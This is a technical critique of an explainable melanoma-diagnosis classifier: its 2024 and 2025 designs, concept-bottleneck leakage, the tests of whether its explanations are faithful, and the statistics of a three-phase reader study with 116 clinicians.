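The 2024 system could learn only from images with criterion labels. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) thought this kept it from performing well enough on new images. They added 1,654 biopsied lesions from several clinics to the 1,981 in the original collection, and changed the network so that it could learn from images with a diagnosis but no criterion labels.

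The revised network has two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the criteria, and both read the same image features. For an image without criterion labels, training adjusts only the diagnosis. For an image with them, it uses all three penalties. With $L_D$ for the penalty on a wrong diagnosis, and $m_i$ equal to 1 if image $i$ has criterion labels and 0 if it doesn't, the loss for one image has the form

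$$L_i = \lambda_D L_D + m_i\,(\lambda_C L_C + \lambda_A L_A)$$

This version was more accurate than the plain network on images from the same sources as its training data, but not on images from a clinic that contributed no training data.

| Balanced accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Explained network | Plain ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, internal test | 81% (75.6–86.3%) | 80% (74.4–85.4%) |
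| 2025, internal test | 86.5% (83.2–90.0%) | 83.6% (79.3–87.7%) |
| 2025, external test | 76.9% (71.6–82.1%) | 77.1% (71.8–82.3%) |

The new design can't account for the whole rise from 81% to 86.5%, because the plain network also improved, by 3.6 points. Much of the gain probably comes from the additional training images or an easier test set. Both networks lost several points at the unfamiliar clinic, and the explainable one lost nearly ten. Learning the criteria as well as the diagnosis apparently did not protect it from a change of clinic.

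The display also became simpler, showing only the highest-scoring criterion, whereas the 2024 version had listed every criterion it detected. Chanda and colleagues thought the longer lists, which included doubtful findings, may have confused people. They also reasoned that the highest-scoring criterion was most likely to be correct.

### When the diagnosis and the criterion disagree

An example explanation in the preprint, which Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, begins "The AI predicted Melanoma because of" and names pseudopods or radial lines along part of the edge. This explanation would have been incomplete in the 2024 system, which needed two criteria to diagnose melanoma, but the criterion it named would have been one of those counted. In the 2025 system, the "because" has no such basis, since the diagnosis output doesn't receive the criterion scores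 and would be the same if the score for radial lines were zero.

| | Diagnosis computed from | Effect of correcting a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| DermX | Characteristics and image features | Can change the diagnosis, but the image features also count |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Number of melanoma criteria | Can change the diagnosis |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Image features | None |

The two outputs will usually agree because they share almost the whole network, but they can conflict. Suppose the diagnosis output gives a lesion a melanoma probability of 0.35, so the answer is nevus, while the criterion output scores grey patterns at 0.8 and "only one pattern and only one colour" at 0.6. If the display shows the top-scoring criterion, the dermatologist will read that the lesion is a nevus because of grey patterns, which are a sign of melanoma. That is confusing, but it is also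 a useful warning. If the software instead shows the top-scoring criterion from the nevus list, the explanation will sound sensible and the dermatologist will not see the conflict.

Chanda and colleagues do not say in the article which of these the software does, or how often the outputs conflict. Anyone who wants to use the explanation to catch mistakes needs to know this. Something similar could happen in the 2024 version, which counted a lesion with strong evidence of only one melanoma criterion as a nevus, but a dermatologist who knew that rule could work out why.

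Chanda and colleagues could have kept the bottleneck and still used the images without criterion labels by training the criterion scores and the diagnosis jointly. Joint training uses errors in the diagnosis to correct the criterion scores as well, so it doesn't need criterion labels for every image. They would have had to replace the fixed count with a smooth function. Joint training also risks leakage, because on images without criterion labels the score for "grey patterns" could drift towards whatever improves the diagnosis.

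One argument for the parallel design is that its separate diagnosis output can use patterns that people haven't noticed, some of which may be genuine signs of melanoma. Chanda and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that forcing a classifier to use human criteria gives up these patterns. But when the diagnosis rests on one of them, the screen will still show a criterion from the dermatologists' list.

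## Whether the explanations show what the classifier used

When a classifier diagnoses melanoma and reports "grey patterns", a dermatologist can ask whether the lesion has grey patterns (presence), whether other dermatologists would name them too (agreement), and whether the classifier used them to make the diagnosis (use). The explanation's faithfulness depends only on use. The three answers can differ; for example, a classifier may use a structure that is present but that dermatologists seldom mention.

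Chanda and colleagues ran four tests on the 2024 version of their system. None of them measures whether the criteria are present, which would require reliable labels for every criterion.

| Test | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of criteria with clinicians' choices | 0.27, against 0.28 between clinicians | Agreement |
| Overlap of heat maps with clinicians' regions | 0.48, against 0.39 for a plain network | Agreement on location |
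| Average heat inside the lesion divided by average heat outside | 35.9, against 4.1 for a plain network | Use of the lesion or its surroundings |
| Change in output after scrambling the highlighted pixels | Varies with the share of the image scrambled | Use of a region |

### Agreement with clinicians

For the first comparison in the table, clinicians diagnosed lesions without help and picked criteria from the same list that the system uses. The system disagreed with clinicians about as much as they disagreed with one another. This describes the overlap more accurately than calling it strong alignment, as Chanda and colleagues do. The median overlap was close to zero in both comparisons, so about half of the paired lists in each had almost nothing in common.

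The average overlap also depends heavily on the diagnosis. The criteria overlapped by 0.46 when clinician and system both diagnosed melanoma, and by 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus. In the other 218 of the 1,089 comparisons, where they disagreed on the diagnosis, the average was roughly 0.04. This is unsurprising because melanomas and nevi have separate lists of criteria, but it means two readers can score well largely by reaching the same diagnosis. A fairer benchmark would compare the system only with pairs of clinicians who agreed on the diagnosis.

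### Heat maps in the right place

The plain network, trained without criteria or expert outlines, reached a region overlap of 0.39, probably because both it and clinicians focus mostly on the lesion. The explained network reached 0.48, but its training penalized heat maps that differed from dermatologists' outlines. The test therefore mainly shows that this training worked on new images.

A network can satisfy such a penalty without relying on the criterion, most simply by responding to something else in the same place. If the thick lines on the left of a lesion are also its darkest part, a network that responds to darkness will produce the same map as one that responds to lines.

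The network can also use information from outside the highlighted region. Grad-CAM shows which cells of the network's final grid raised the score, but after many layers, each cell's value can depend on pixels from the whole photograph. For example, the network could learn a feature that detects pigment at a cell's location together with a ruler anywhere in the image. If there were a ruler in the corner of the photograph, this feature would be active only in the cells over the lesion, so the ruler would raise the score while the map highlighted the lesion. There is no evidence that Chanda and colleagues' network does this, but their penalty would not prevent it.

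The ratio of heat inside the lesion to heat outside has the same weakness. If a lesion covers 30% of an image, a ratio of 35.9 means that about 94% of the total heat is inside it, and a ratio of 4.1 means about 64%. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the plain network learned false associations significantly more often. But some of its heat outside the lesion may be harmless, because the cells are coarse and heat from a cell on the border spreads onto the surrounding skin.

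The exact ratios are also puzzling. Chanda and colleagues left four of the plain network's values out of their plot because they were above 300. Those four alone would bring the average over all 200 test images to at least 6, so the 4.1 can't be a simple average that includes them. But the explained network had 19 values above 300, so the direction of the difference isn't in doubt.

The scrambling test gives the best evidence of the four about what the classifier used, because it is the only one that changes the image. Chanda and colleagues randomised the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as important and measured how much the output changed. They repeated this with thresholds from 5 to 95 and concluded that their system had become more interpretable while staying faithful.

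But scrambling a region destroys everything in it, including lines, colours and any ink. A large drop shows that something in the region mattered, but it would be just as large if the network had used the colour and its explanation had named the lines. Scrambled pixels also don't look like a photograph of skin, so part of the drop may come from the noise. Scrambling an equally large area elsewhere in the lesion would show how much of it does.

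### How a criterion score can carry the diagnosis

A criterion score can also contain more than its name suggests. This is leakage, and it matters most in concept bottleneck models.

In the invented example below, neither lesion has grey patterns. The network has learned to give a slightly higher "grey patterns" score to images that resemble melanomas in some other way. The final layer multiplies the score by 50, subtracts 4 and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function.

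| | Melanoma | Nevus |
|---|---|---|
| Grey patterns, according to experts | Absent | Absent |
| Grey patterns, network's score | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Score × 50 − 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Melanoma probability | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Both scores are so low that a reader would conclude grey patterns are absent, but the difference between them is enough for the classifier to get both diagnoses right.

Joint training rewards this because the diagnosis penalty falls by more than the criterion penalty rises. Raising the melanoma's score from 0.04 to 0.12 increases the cross-entropy penalty for the criterion by 0.09, from 0.04 to 0.13. The resulting difference in scores reduces the penalty for the diagnosis by 0.56, from 0.69 (the penalty for a 50/50 guess) to 0.13.

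This causes an error when a dermatologist corrects the model. She looks at the melanoma, correctly sees no grey patterns, and changes the score from 0.12 to 0. The sum drops to −4, the probability of melanoma falls to 0.02, and the model's correct diagnosis of melanoma changes to nevus.

A low score can give useful information about the criterion. For example, a lesion might score 0.12 because it has a faint trace of grey. There is leakage if melanomas and nevi that look equally grey get different scores.

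*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a form of shortcut learning. A bottleneck assumes that once the true concepts are known, the image adds nothing about the answer:

$$y \perp x \mid c$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ is the true concepts and $y$ is the answer. Leakage occurs when this assumption fails, because the image then contains useful information that the concepts leave out. The assumption probably fails for melanoma, because surface criteria are unlikely to determine a diagnosis made from tissue.

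### Scores that predict too much

One way to detect leakage is to check whether a predicted concept is more informative than its true value. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) did this with knee x-rays, training bottleneck models that each had only one of the ten concepts used to grade arthritis. For one concept, the true value predicted the grade with a typical error of 0.78, while the jointly trained score had an error of 0.45, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The score must have carried information about the grade beyond the concept itself.

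When the concept predictor and the grading function were trained independently, the error was 0.79, about what the true concept allows. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore suggested that independent training may be the only version that works as intended. But on bird photographs, the heat map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird under both kinds of training. They caution that existing heat-map methods may be unsuited to bottlenecks.

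Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when the concept predictor is not trained on the final task. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits, none of them a 4 or a 5, to output two scores, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5". Then they froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy. The true concept labels would have given 50%, because both concepts were false for every image.

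A concept score between 0 and 1 can leak extra information because it also reflects how closely an image resembles the concept. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so a score for "four" helps to tell nines from zeros. Some criteria in Chanda and colleagues' list could leak in the same way if a model used their raw scores. "Parallel lines on the skin ridges" applies only to palms and soles, but the network will still give a mole on the back a score for it, and that score may vary with the mole's appearance.

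Mahinpei and colleagues then tested what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was "yes" if at least two were true. A network given the true values of only two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with scores for the same two concepts reached 0.999, so its scores also encoded the missing one. Adding an unnamed score to absorb the missing concept did not reliably work. In a separate experiment, forcing the scores to be uncorrelated also failed to stop leakage, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other.

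*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an extreme case among bottlenecks trained to identify 200 bird species. One jointly trained model put so little weight on the concepts that it got all 112 of them right in only 0.1% of photographs, yet it named the correct species in 82.1%. Its species accuracy also fell as the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values, as in the example of the corrected grey patterns.

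### Remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy is to round every score to "absent" or "present" before the final step, so that the 0.12 and the 0.04 both become 0. Patrício and colleagues do this in their two-step method before passing the criteria to a language model, and Chanda and colleagues' 2024 rule does it by counting detected criteria.

Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to rounding by predicting the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already predicted. In dermoscopy, such a model could learn that a lesion with a typical network is unlikely to also have an atypical one.

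| Model on bird photographs | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, joint training with a low weight on concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Rounded concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Rounded concepts, predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

If the list itself is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, which is a set of unnamed concepts that the model learns from the data. A user can include the side channel for accuracy, or leave it out when the named concepts must explain the whole answer. It also lets them estimate how complete the named concepts are:

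$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If the named dermoscopic criteria had a $C$ of 0.6, they would contain 60% of the information about the diagnosis that the image and the criteria contain together. Knowing $C$ for melanoma would show how much of an accurate diagnosis has to come from something other than the criteria.

Rounding concepts to yes or no doesn't always keep out extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal more about an image than one would expect. Rounding also can't remove information about the diagnosis that was already in the training labels.

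De Santis and colleagues demonstrated the problem with labels using an existing method for birds, which assigns each concept to certain species in advance and looks for it only in photographs of those species. When they replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model became about as accurate as an ordinary network, using only one or two concepts per decision. If a label can be positive for only one species, learning the label is nearly the same as learning the species, so its name hardly matters. When they searched for each concept in all the photographs, accuracy fell sharply for both random phrases and real concepts.

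Chanda and colleagues' labels have a milder form of this problem, because the dermatologists who made them knew the diagnosis. The dermatologists chose features they could see, so the labels are far more meaningful than "bird pizza". But "grey patterns" still partly means "melanoma", and rounding the scores won't change that.

Researchers could measure this with labels from dermatologists who had not been told the diagnosis. They would count how often the system reports grey patterns in lesions that the dermatologists labelled as having none. If it did so in 30% of the melanomas and 5% of the nevi, its "grey patterns" output would depend on more than the named criterion. The cause might be the labelling or a visible feature that often accompanies melanoma, but the name would be misleading either way.

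Other recent work makes leakage easier to detect. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated images of fictional robots and assigned each robot to one of two types using a rule they wrote. They therefore knew which body parts mattered and could correct every concept perfectly. When they made these corrections, an ordinary bottleneck trained on the right concepts improved from 84.5% to 92.0%, but one trained on concepts that CLIP had labelled fell from 71.9% to 53.6%.

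To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each of the model's scores with the yes-or-no answer it implied, so that 0.12 became 0 and 0.93 became 1. No concept changed from present to absent or the reverse, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had relied on differences between scores that meant the same thing to a human reader. This check needs no new concept labels, so developers could run it on any melanoma bottleneck that uses raw scores. Skirzyński and colleagues also found that corrections lowered accuracy on two real datasets.

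Rounding alone is not enough when a concept is missing. In one of their robot experiments, the training images lacked four of the ten foot shapes, so the concept list did too. With every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. Three more elaborate designs that pass extra image information to the final step did not make up for the missing concepts either. A rare melanoma whose main sign is absent from the list would cause the same problem.

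### What a fixed rule guarantees

A good defence of bottlenecks like Chanda and colleagues' 2024 system is that the final step is a count anyone can check. If the system detects grey patterns and thick lines and no other melanoma criterion, those two detections are the exact reason for its melanoma diagnosis. A ruler or the surrounding skin cannot affect the diagnosis after the criteria have been counted. Neither Grad-CAM nor concept activation vectors can guarantee this, because both only approximate what a network did.

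However, the guarantee covers only what the system detected, and a dermatologist needs to know whether those features are actually present in the skin. De Santis and colleagues point out that a bottleneck's final layer is interpretable but its concept predictions remain a black box. If violet ink raises the "grey patterns" score above the threshold, the system will correctly report that it diagnosed melanoma because it detected grey patterns, even though the ink caused that detection and therefore the diagnosis.

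The 2025 version uses the separate outputs that Chanda and colleagues introduced, so its "grey patterns" score cannot affect the diagnosis, although the grey patterns in the skin might. Its explanation can therefore be true of the lesion, but the design does not ensure this. Concept activation vectors could test whether the diagnosis output is sensitive to a direction in the network's activations that represents grey patterns, but such tests are unreliable when criteria tend to occur together.

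Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, studied whether networks detect a concept from its local region, the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. A network that detects "red fruit" should respond to the fruit and ignore the bowl beside it. They found that many concept models fail this requirement, sometimes even when the training data contain no misleading correlation. They distinguish this problem from leakage, in which a concept's score contains hidden information about the final answer. A score without leakage can still depend on the wrong part of the image.

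### What audits have found

Surgical ink is a well-documented example of an irrelevant feature that changes a melanoma classifier's output. Dermatologists often mark suspicious lesions before removing them, so ink can be more common in photographs of melanomas. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial classifier on images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas with and without ink markings.

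| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Without markings | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| With markings | 100% | 45.8% |
| With markings cropped out | 100% | 97.2% |

The ink caused the classifier to mistake 41 more nevi for melanomas. Sensitivity rose slightly, so testing the classifier only on marked melanomas would not have revealed the problem. The experiment is convincing because the markings changed while the lesions stayed the same. Cropping also affects a classifier, which may be why specificity was higher on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones.

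An experiment like this requires researchers to suspect the ink beforehand. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to look for features without choosing them in advance. The researchers trained generative models to alter an image until a classifier's prediction changed, while keeping the image otherwise similar. Dermatologists then compared the altered images and described the differences. If the version with the higher melanoma score consistently has darker, more uneven pigment, the classifier probably responds to pigment.

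They audited five classifiers this way, using dermoscopic and ordinary photographs. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also on features that should not matter, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

Colour balance is an especially difficult problem for heat-map explanations. Chanda and colleagues compared the heat inside and outside the lesion because, they argue, misleading artefacts almost always lie around it. That is reasonable for rulers and ink, but a bluish tint affects every pixel, including those inside the lesion. A network could misclassify the tint as grey patterns, highlight exactly the region that a dermatologist would outline, and still get an excellent ratio of inside to outside heat.

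Generated images are also limited as explanations because the generator may change several features together, such as pigment and skin texture, even if only one of them affected the classifier. Dermatologists can describe only the differences they notice. The method is therefore better at identifying features the classifier might use than at measuring how much each one affects its output.

### A test that would settle it

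To find out whether a classifier used radial lines, researchers would need to change the radial lines and leave everything else alone. Raman and colleagues' masking test is a useful model. Write $g_j(x)$ for the score of criterion $j$ on image $x$, and $M(x,k)$ for the image after covering the region of criterion $k$. The test compares two changes:

$$\big|g_j(M(x,j)) - g_j(x)\big| \quad\text{and}\quad \big|g_j(M(x,k)) - g_j(x)\big|$$

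Covering a criterion should greatly change the network's score for it, while covering a different criterion elsewhere in the image should leave that score almost unchanged. If the score for radial lines falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the lines are covered, but only to 0.78 when some distant globules are covered, the network probably detects radial lines from the right area.

Masking alone wouldn't be enough for skin lesions, because a patch over the edge of a lesion changes its outline and several criteria often share the same area. It would be better to replace the radial lines with realistic skin and pigment, using a generative model or careful manual editing. Dermatologists who don't know the purpose of each edit would then label the criteria in the edited images, and researchers would keep only the edits that removed the intended criterion and left the others intact.

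Suppose the 2024 system diagnoses melanoma because it has detected exactly two melanoma criteria, radial lines along part of the edge and grey patterns. If it detects both from the right features, each edit has a predictable result:

| Edit to the image | Radial lines score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the radial lines | Falls below the threshold | Changes to nevus |
| Edit an equally large area with no listed criterion | Hardly changes | Stays melanoma |
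| Add ink or a ruler beside the lesion | Hardly changes | Stays melanoma |
| Shift the colour balance slightly | Hardly changes | Stays melanoma |

If the system still reported radial lines after they were removed, it would be detecting something else. If ink pushed a criterion's score over the threshold in lesions without that criterion, the classifier would have the fault that Winkler and colleagues found, but the explanation would present it as a dermatological finding. Researchers should also paint radial lines into nevi, because a network might react to any edit at the edge of a lesion, whether it adds or removes lines.

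The same edits would work for the 2025 system, with the melanoma probability as the main result. If removing the radial lines lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, the lines mattered for that lesion. If the probability stayed at 0.9, the network may not have used the lines, or the other signs of melanoma may have been enough without them. Removing criteria in pairs as well as one at a time would help to separate these possibilities.

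Some criteria don't suit this test. "Only one pattern and only one colour" describes the whole lesion, so it has no separate region to edit. Regression can spread across most of a lesion, and removing it would change the colours that other criteria depend on.

A weaker version of the test needs no image editing. HAM10000 often has several photographs of the same lesion, which differ in framing and magnification, for example. The lesion's criteria should be almost the same in each. If the "grey patterns" score rises from 0.2 in one photograph to 0.8 in another, and dermatologists see equal amounts of grey in both, the network is responding to something about the photograph rather than the lesion. Stable scores would be less informative, because a ruler or tint that affects the score may appear in every photograph of the lesion.

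## The three-phase study of 116 clinicians

Explanations can help a dermatologist even if they describe the classifier imperfectly. Chanda and colleagues tested whether the explanations from their 2024 system do help. Between July and December 2022, clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times, first unaided, then with the classifier's diagnosis alone (plain advice), and finally with the same diagnosis and its explanation (explained advice). They were clearly more accurate with plain advice than unaided. With explained advice, they were slightly more confident and trusting than with plain advice, but the further rise in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

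### The participants and their task

The 116 people who finished the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one nurse consultant who specialised in skin cancer screening. According to the study's *Reporting summary*, they came from at least 33 countries, and 41 had worked as dermatologists for more than ten years. The researchers emailed their own contacts, members of the International Society for Dermoscopy, and university and private clinics, and offered participants credit as collaborators on the article. They acknowledge that recruiting this way favoured university clinicians with an interest in research.

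Chanda and colleagues randomly divided the participants into 14 groups and gave each group its own set of 14 lesions, seven melanomas and seven nevi. Everyone assessed 15 images, because the third was repeated without warning after the twelfth. The repeat could be used to measure how often people give different answers for the same image, but the article reports no result for it.

The sets were small because the first phase was slow. In a pilot study, Chanda and colleagues had given 12 dermatologists half an hour to work through 40 images, and had badly underestimated how long it would take them to learn the software and the list of criteria.

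| | Unaided (July–October) | Plain advice (November) | Explained advice (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown with the image | Nothing | Classifier's diagnosis | Diagnosis, criteria, marked regions, strength of evidence |
| Participant gives | Diagnosis, criteria and their locations, confidence | Diagnosis, confidence, trust | Diagnosis, confidence, trust |

The possible diagnoses were "nevus (leave in)", "nevus (excise)" and "melanoma". Participants rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the classifier's decision from 1 to 10. At least two weeks passed between phases. Participants saw the same images in the same order each time, and nobody told them that the images were repeated. In both phases with advice, participants knew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. They also had tables that translated between the system's descriptive terms and those of the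 seven-point checklist.

### Less than one lesion per clinician

For the main analysis, both nevus answers counted as "nevus". A supplementary table gives results for the decision to remove the lesion, where "nevus (excise)" counts as a removal.

| | Unaided | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas called melanoma (sensitivity) | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
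| Nevi called nevus (specificity) | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas marked for removal | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi left in | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

Balanced accuracy rose by 6.1 points with advice that had no explanations (P < 0.0001). Of the 109 participants in this comparison, 77 improved and 31 got worse. Adding explanations raised balanced accuracy by only another 0.9 points (P = 0.34). In that comparison, 52 participants improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

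These percentages are coarse measures of any one participant. Recognising one more of the seven melanomas raises a participant's sensitivity by 14.3 points and her balanced accuracy by half of that, about 7 points, so nobody could improve by just 2 points. The average gain of 0.9 points therefore amounts to one more correct lesion for every eight participants, and even the gain from plain advice is less than one lesion per participant. A clinician who hesitates over two lesions can easily move up or down by 7 or 14 points by chance.

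A non-significant result with such coarse scores doesn't show that explanations have no effect. If the P value is uncorrected for multiple tests, it implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +3 points for the difference between plain and explained advice. The gain the same group reported in 2025 falls within that range.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was 81%, so a participant who copied its every diagnosis would probably have beaten the average participant by about 8 points. Participants agreed with the classifier slightly more often with explanations than without them, on 79.5% of images compared with 77.1% (P = 0.009). Agreement also rose on images the classifier got wrong, though not significantly.

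The removal figures matter more to a patient, because a melanoma that a doctor mistakes for a doubtful nevus still goes to the pathologist if the doctor removes it. The share of melanomas that participants would have removed rose by almost 16 points with plain advice, and by only a further 0.1 points when explanations were added. The share they called melanoma rose by 4 points with explanations. So the explanations seem mostly to have changed what participants called lesions they would already have removed.

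Participants also left fewer nevi alone when the advice was explained (46.0% compared with 48.8%). The average of the two removal figures fell from 69.6% to 68.2%. Chanda and colleagues give no significance test for these small differences, which provide no evidence that explanations improved the decision to operate.

In a blog post about the study, Chanda and colleagues write that they had expected accuracy to rise along with confidence and trust, which it did not. In their 2025 article, they suggest that, besides the long lists of criteria, the classifier's lower accuracy and the extra work of rating confidence and trust may have contributed. The ratings are not a very convincing reason, because participants also had to give them with plain advice. They could have hidden a benefit only if they interfered more with reading an explanation than with reading a diagnosis alone.

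### A quarter of a point

Chanda and colleagues report that advice with explanations raised clinicians' confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52% compared with advice without them (both P < 0.0001). A supplementary table gives the average ratings.

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Unaided | Plain advice | Explained advice | Rise from plain to explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own diagnosis | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 | 0.26 |
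| Trust in the classifier | – | 6.72 | 6.96 | 0.24 |

Relative to the ratings with plain advice, the rises are much smaller than the reported percentages:

$$\frac{7.78-7.52}{7.52} \approx 3.5\%, \qquad \frac{6.96-6.72}{6.72} \approx 3.6\%$$

The article also reports separate averages for cases where the classifier was certain and cases where it was uncertain. Combining them gives the same rise in confidence and a 0.23-point rise in trust.

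Chanda and colleagues do not state in the article or the supplementary table how they calculated the larger percentages. Most likely, they calculated a percentage change for each image a participant rated, then averaged those changes. That method can produce an increase even when the average rating stays the same. For example, if one rating rises from 4 to 6 (50%) and another falls from 6 to 4 (33%), the average rating is still 5, but the average percentage change is an increase of about 8%.

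| | Plain advice | Explained advice | Change in points | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 4 | 6 | +2 | +50% |
| Second rating | 6 | 4 | −2 | −33% |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 0 | +8% |

A rise from a low rating is a larger percentage change than an equal fall from a high rating. People who rate the same image twice rarely give exactly the same number, and this variation alone raises the average percentage change. Very low ratings have the strongest effect, since a change from 1 to 5 counts as +400%.

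This would also explain why trust rose by a larger percentage than confidence but by slightly fewer points. Trust was often low, averaging 4.80 when participants disagreed with the classifier, compared with 7.55 when they agreed. Both increases are better described as about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale than as 12% and 18%. Confidence had already risen more than three times as much, by 0.86 points, between the unaided phase and the phase with plain advice.

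The very small P values also overstate the certainty. The tests treat the 1,714 pairs of ratings as independent, but each participant supplied about 15 of them. If a participant simply rated more generously in December, that one change would count as about 15 separate pieces of evidence. An analysis that allowed for this would give wider confidence intervals, though it might still find a rise.

Agreement had a much larger effect on trust than explanations did. Trust was 2.75 points higher when participants agreed with the classifier (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.80). They agreed with it on 2.4% more of the images in the last phase, which alone could account for about 0.07 points (0.024 × 2.75) of the rise in trust. More trust could also have led to more agreement.

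The warning about weak evidence hardly affected the participants. With explained advice, average trust was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence of at least one criterion and 6.96 when it had none. Confidence did differ, at 7.82 with strong evidence and 7.69 without (P = 0.039). But it had also differed slightly with plain advice, at 7.54 and 7.47, when participants could not see how certain the classifier was. The gap was therefore only about 0.06 points wider with the warning, which suggests that the warning did little to help doctors decide when to disregard the advice.

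In the abstract, Chanda and colleagues say that the study highlights dermatologists' willingness to adopt such systems. The participants rated their trust and confidence, but the article does not describe any question about adoption. An increase in trust of a quarter of a point is weak evidence that a clinic would buy or use the software.

### Trust and shared criteria

Chanda and colleagues tested whether participants trusted an explanation more when it named the criteria they would have named themselves. They measured the overlap between the criteria each participant had chosen unaided and those the system reported, using only cases in which the participant and the system agreed on the diagnosis. Participants chose their criteria before seeing the system's explanation, so they could not have copied from it, which strengthens the test.

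The rank correlation between overlap and trust was statistically significant but small (0.087, P = 0.01). Squaring it shows that overlap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking of trust. For melanomas the correlation was 0.23, or about 5% of the variation. For nevi it was −0.1, so participants trusted the system slightly less when it shared more of their criteria. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to the "melanoma simulator" label, which many participants did not accept as an explanation.

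An obvious melanoma could produce a correlation even if participants ignored the explanations. Its criteria are easy to see, so people and the classifier name the same ones, and its diagnosis is easy to believe. The researchers checked for this by repeating the calculation with the trust ratings from plain advice, and found no significant correlation (−0.05). The check is sensible and supports their interpretation, but they published it only for melanomas and nevi together, and the alternative explanation is most plausible for melanomas alone.

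The number of cases behind the 0.23 is also unclear. The article gives 567 melanoma cases and 505 nevus cases, which add up to 1,072, but the overall analysis had only 871. Elsewhere it gives 366 cases in which both participant and classifier diagnosed melanoma, and 366 plus the 505 nevus cases does equal 871.

The published study found a correlation between clinicians' trust in the classifier and how closely their criteria matched the system's. Gesundheitsindustrie BW's press release, *AI-based support system for skin cancer diagnostics explains its decisions*, reports a slightly different finding, that doctors were particularly confident in their own diagnosis when the criteria matched.

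### Who benefited

The participants rated their own experience with dermoscopy on a five-step scale. Seven had basic training and rarely used it, 11 used it occasionally, 31 used it regularly, 52 combined regular use with further education, and 15 regularly took part in scientific discussions about it. The rank correlation between experience and the change in accuracy when explanations were added to the advice was 0.2 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.37, P = 0.03).

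Chanda and colleagues conclude that the most experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and the less experienced ones from plain advice. This is plausible, since someone who knows what radial lines look like can check whether the system has found any. But the most and least experienced groups are very small. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with plain advice and the largest fall with explanations, which is strange for beginners. With seven people, a single lesion moves the group's average by a full point. A group that does unusually well by luck in November will also tend to do worse in December, with or without explanations.

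In their blog post, Chanda and colleagues are more careful, and write that they had too few highly experienced participants to make statistically sound claims. In the published *Peer Review File*, they tell a reviewer that dermatologists who knew the descriptive vocabulary benefited more than those who did not. The data don't support this, because the published scale records how much people used dermoscopy and took part in its science, not which vocabulary they had learned. The 2025 study found no link between experience and benefit, although it measured experience in years.

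### Explained advice always came last

By December, the participants had already assessed every lesion twice and seen the classifier's diagnosis once, so they were used to the rating scales and the classifier. Any change between the second and third phases could come from practice instead of the explanations, since people often become more confident in a task by repeating it.

The fixed order could have raised or lowered accuracy. Practice might improve a clinician's answers, but a clinician who remembered a lesion might repeat November's diagnosis without looking closely at the explanation, which would hide a real benefit. Boredom with a third round could hide it too.

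The gap of at least two weeks makes clinicians less likely to remember the lesions. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* cites a recommendation to wait at least that long, but cautions that people may remember cases for a long time, especially difficult ones. In radiology, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, researchers often wait at least a month and show both the images and the tests in random order. Chanda and colleagues, who used a fixed order again in 2025, acknowledge that the first reading may influence the second. They consider a large influence unlikely because doctors in radiological studies recognised few of the images they had seen before. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about memory, but it doesn't address the effect of practice at the task, which persists even if clinicians forget every lesion.

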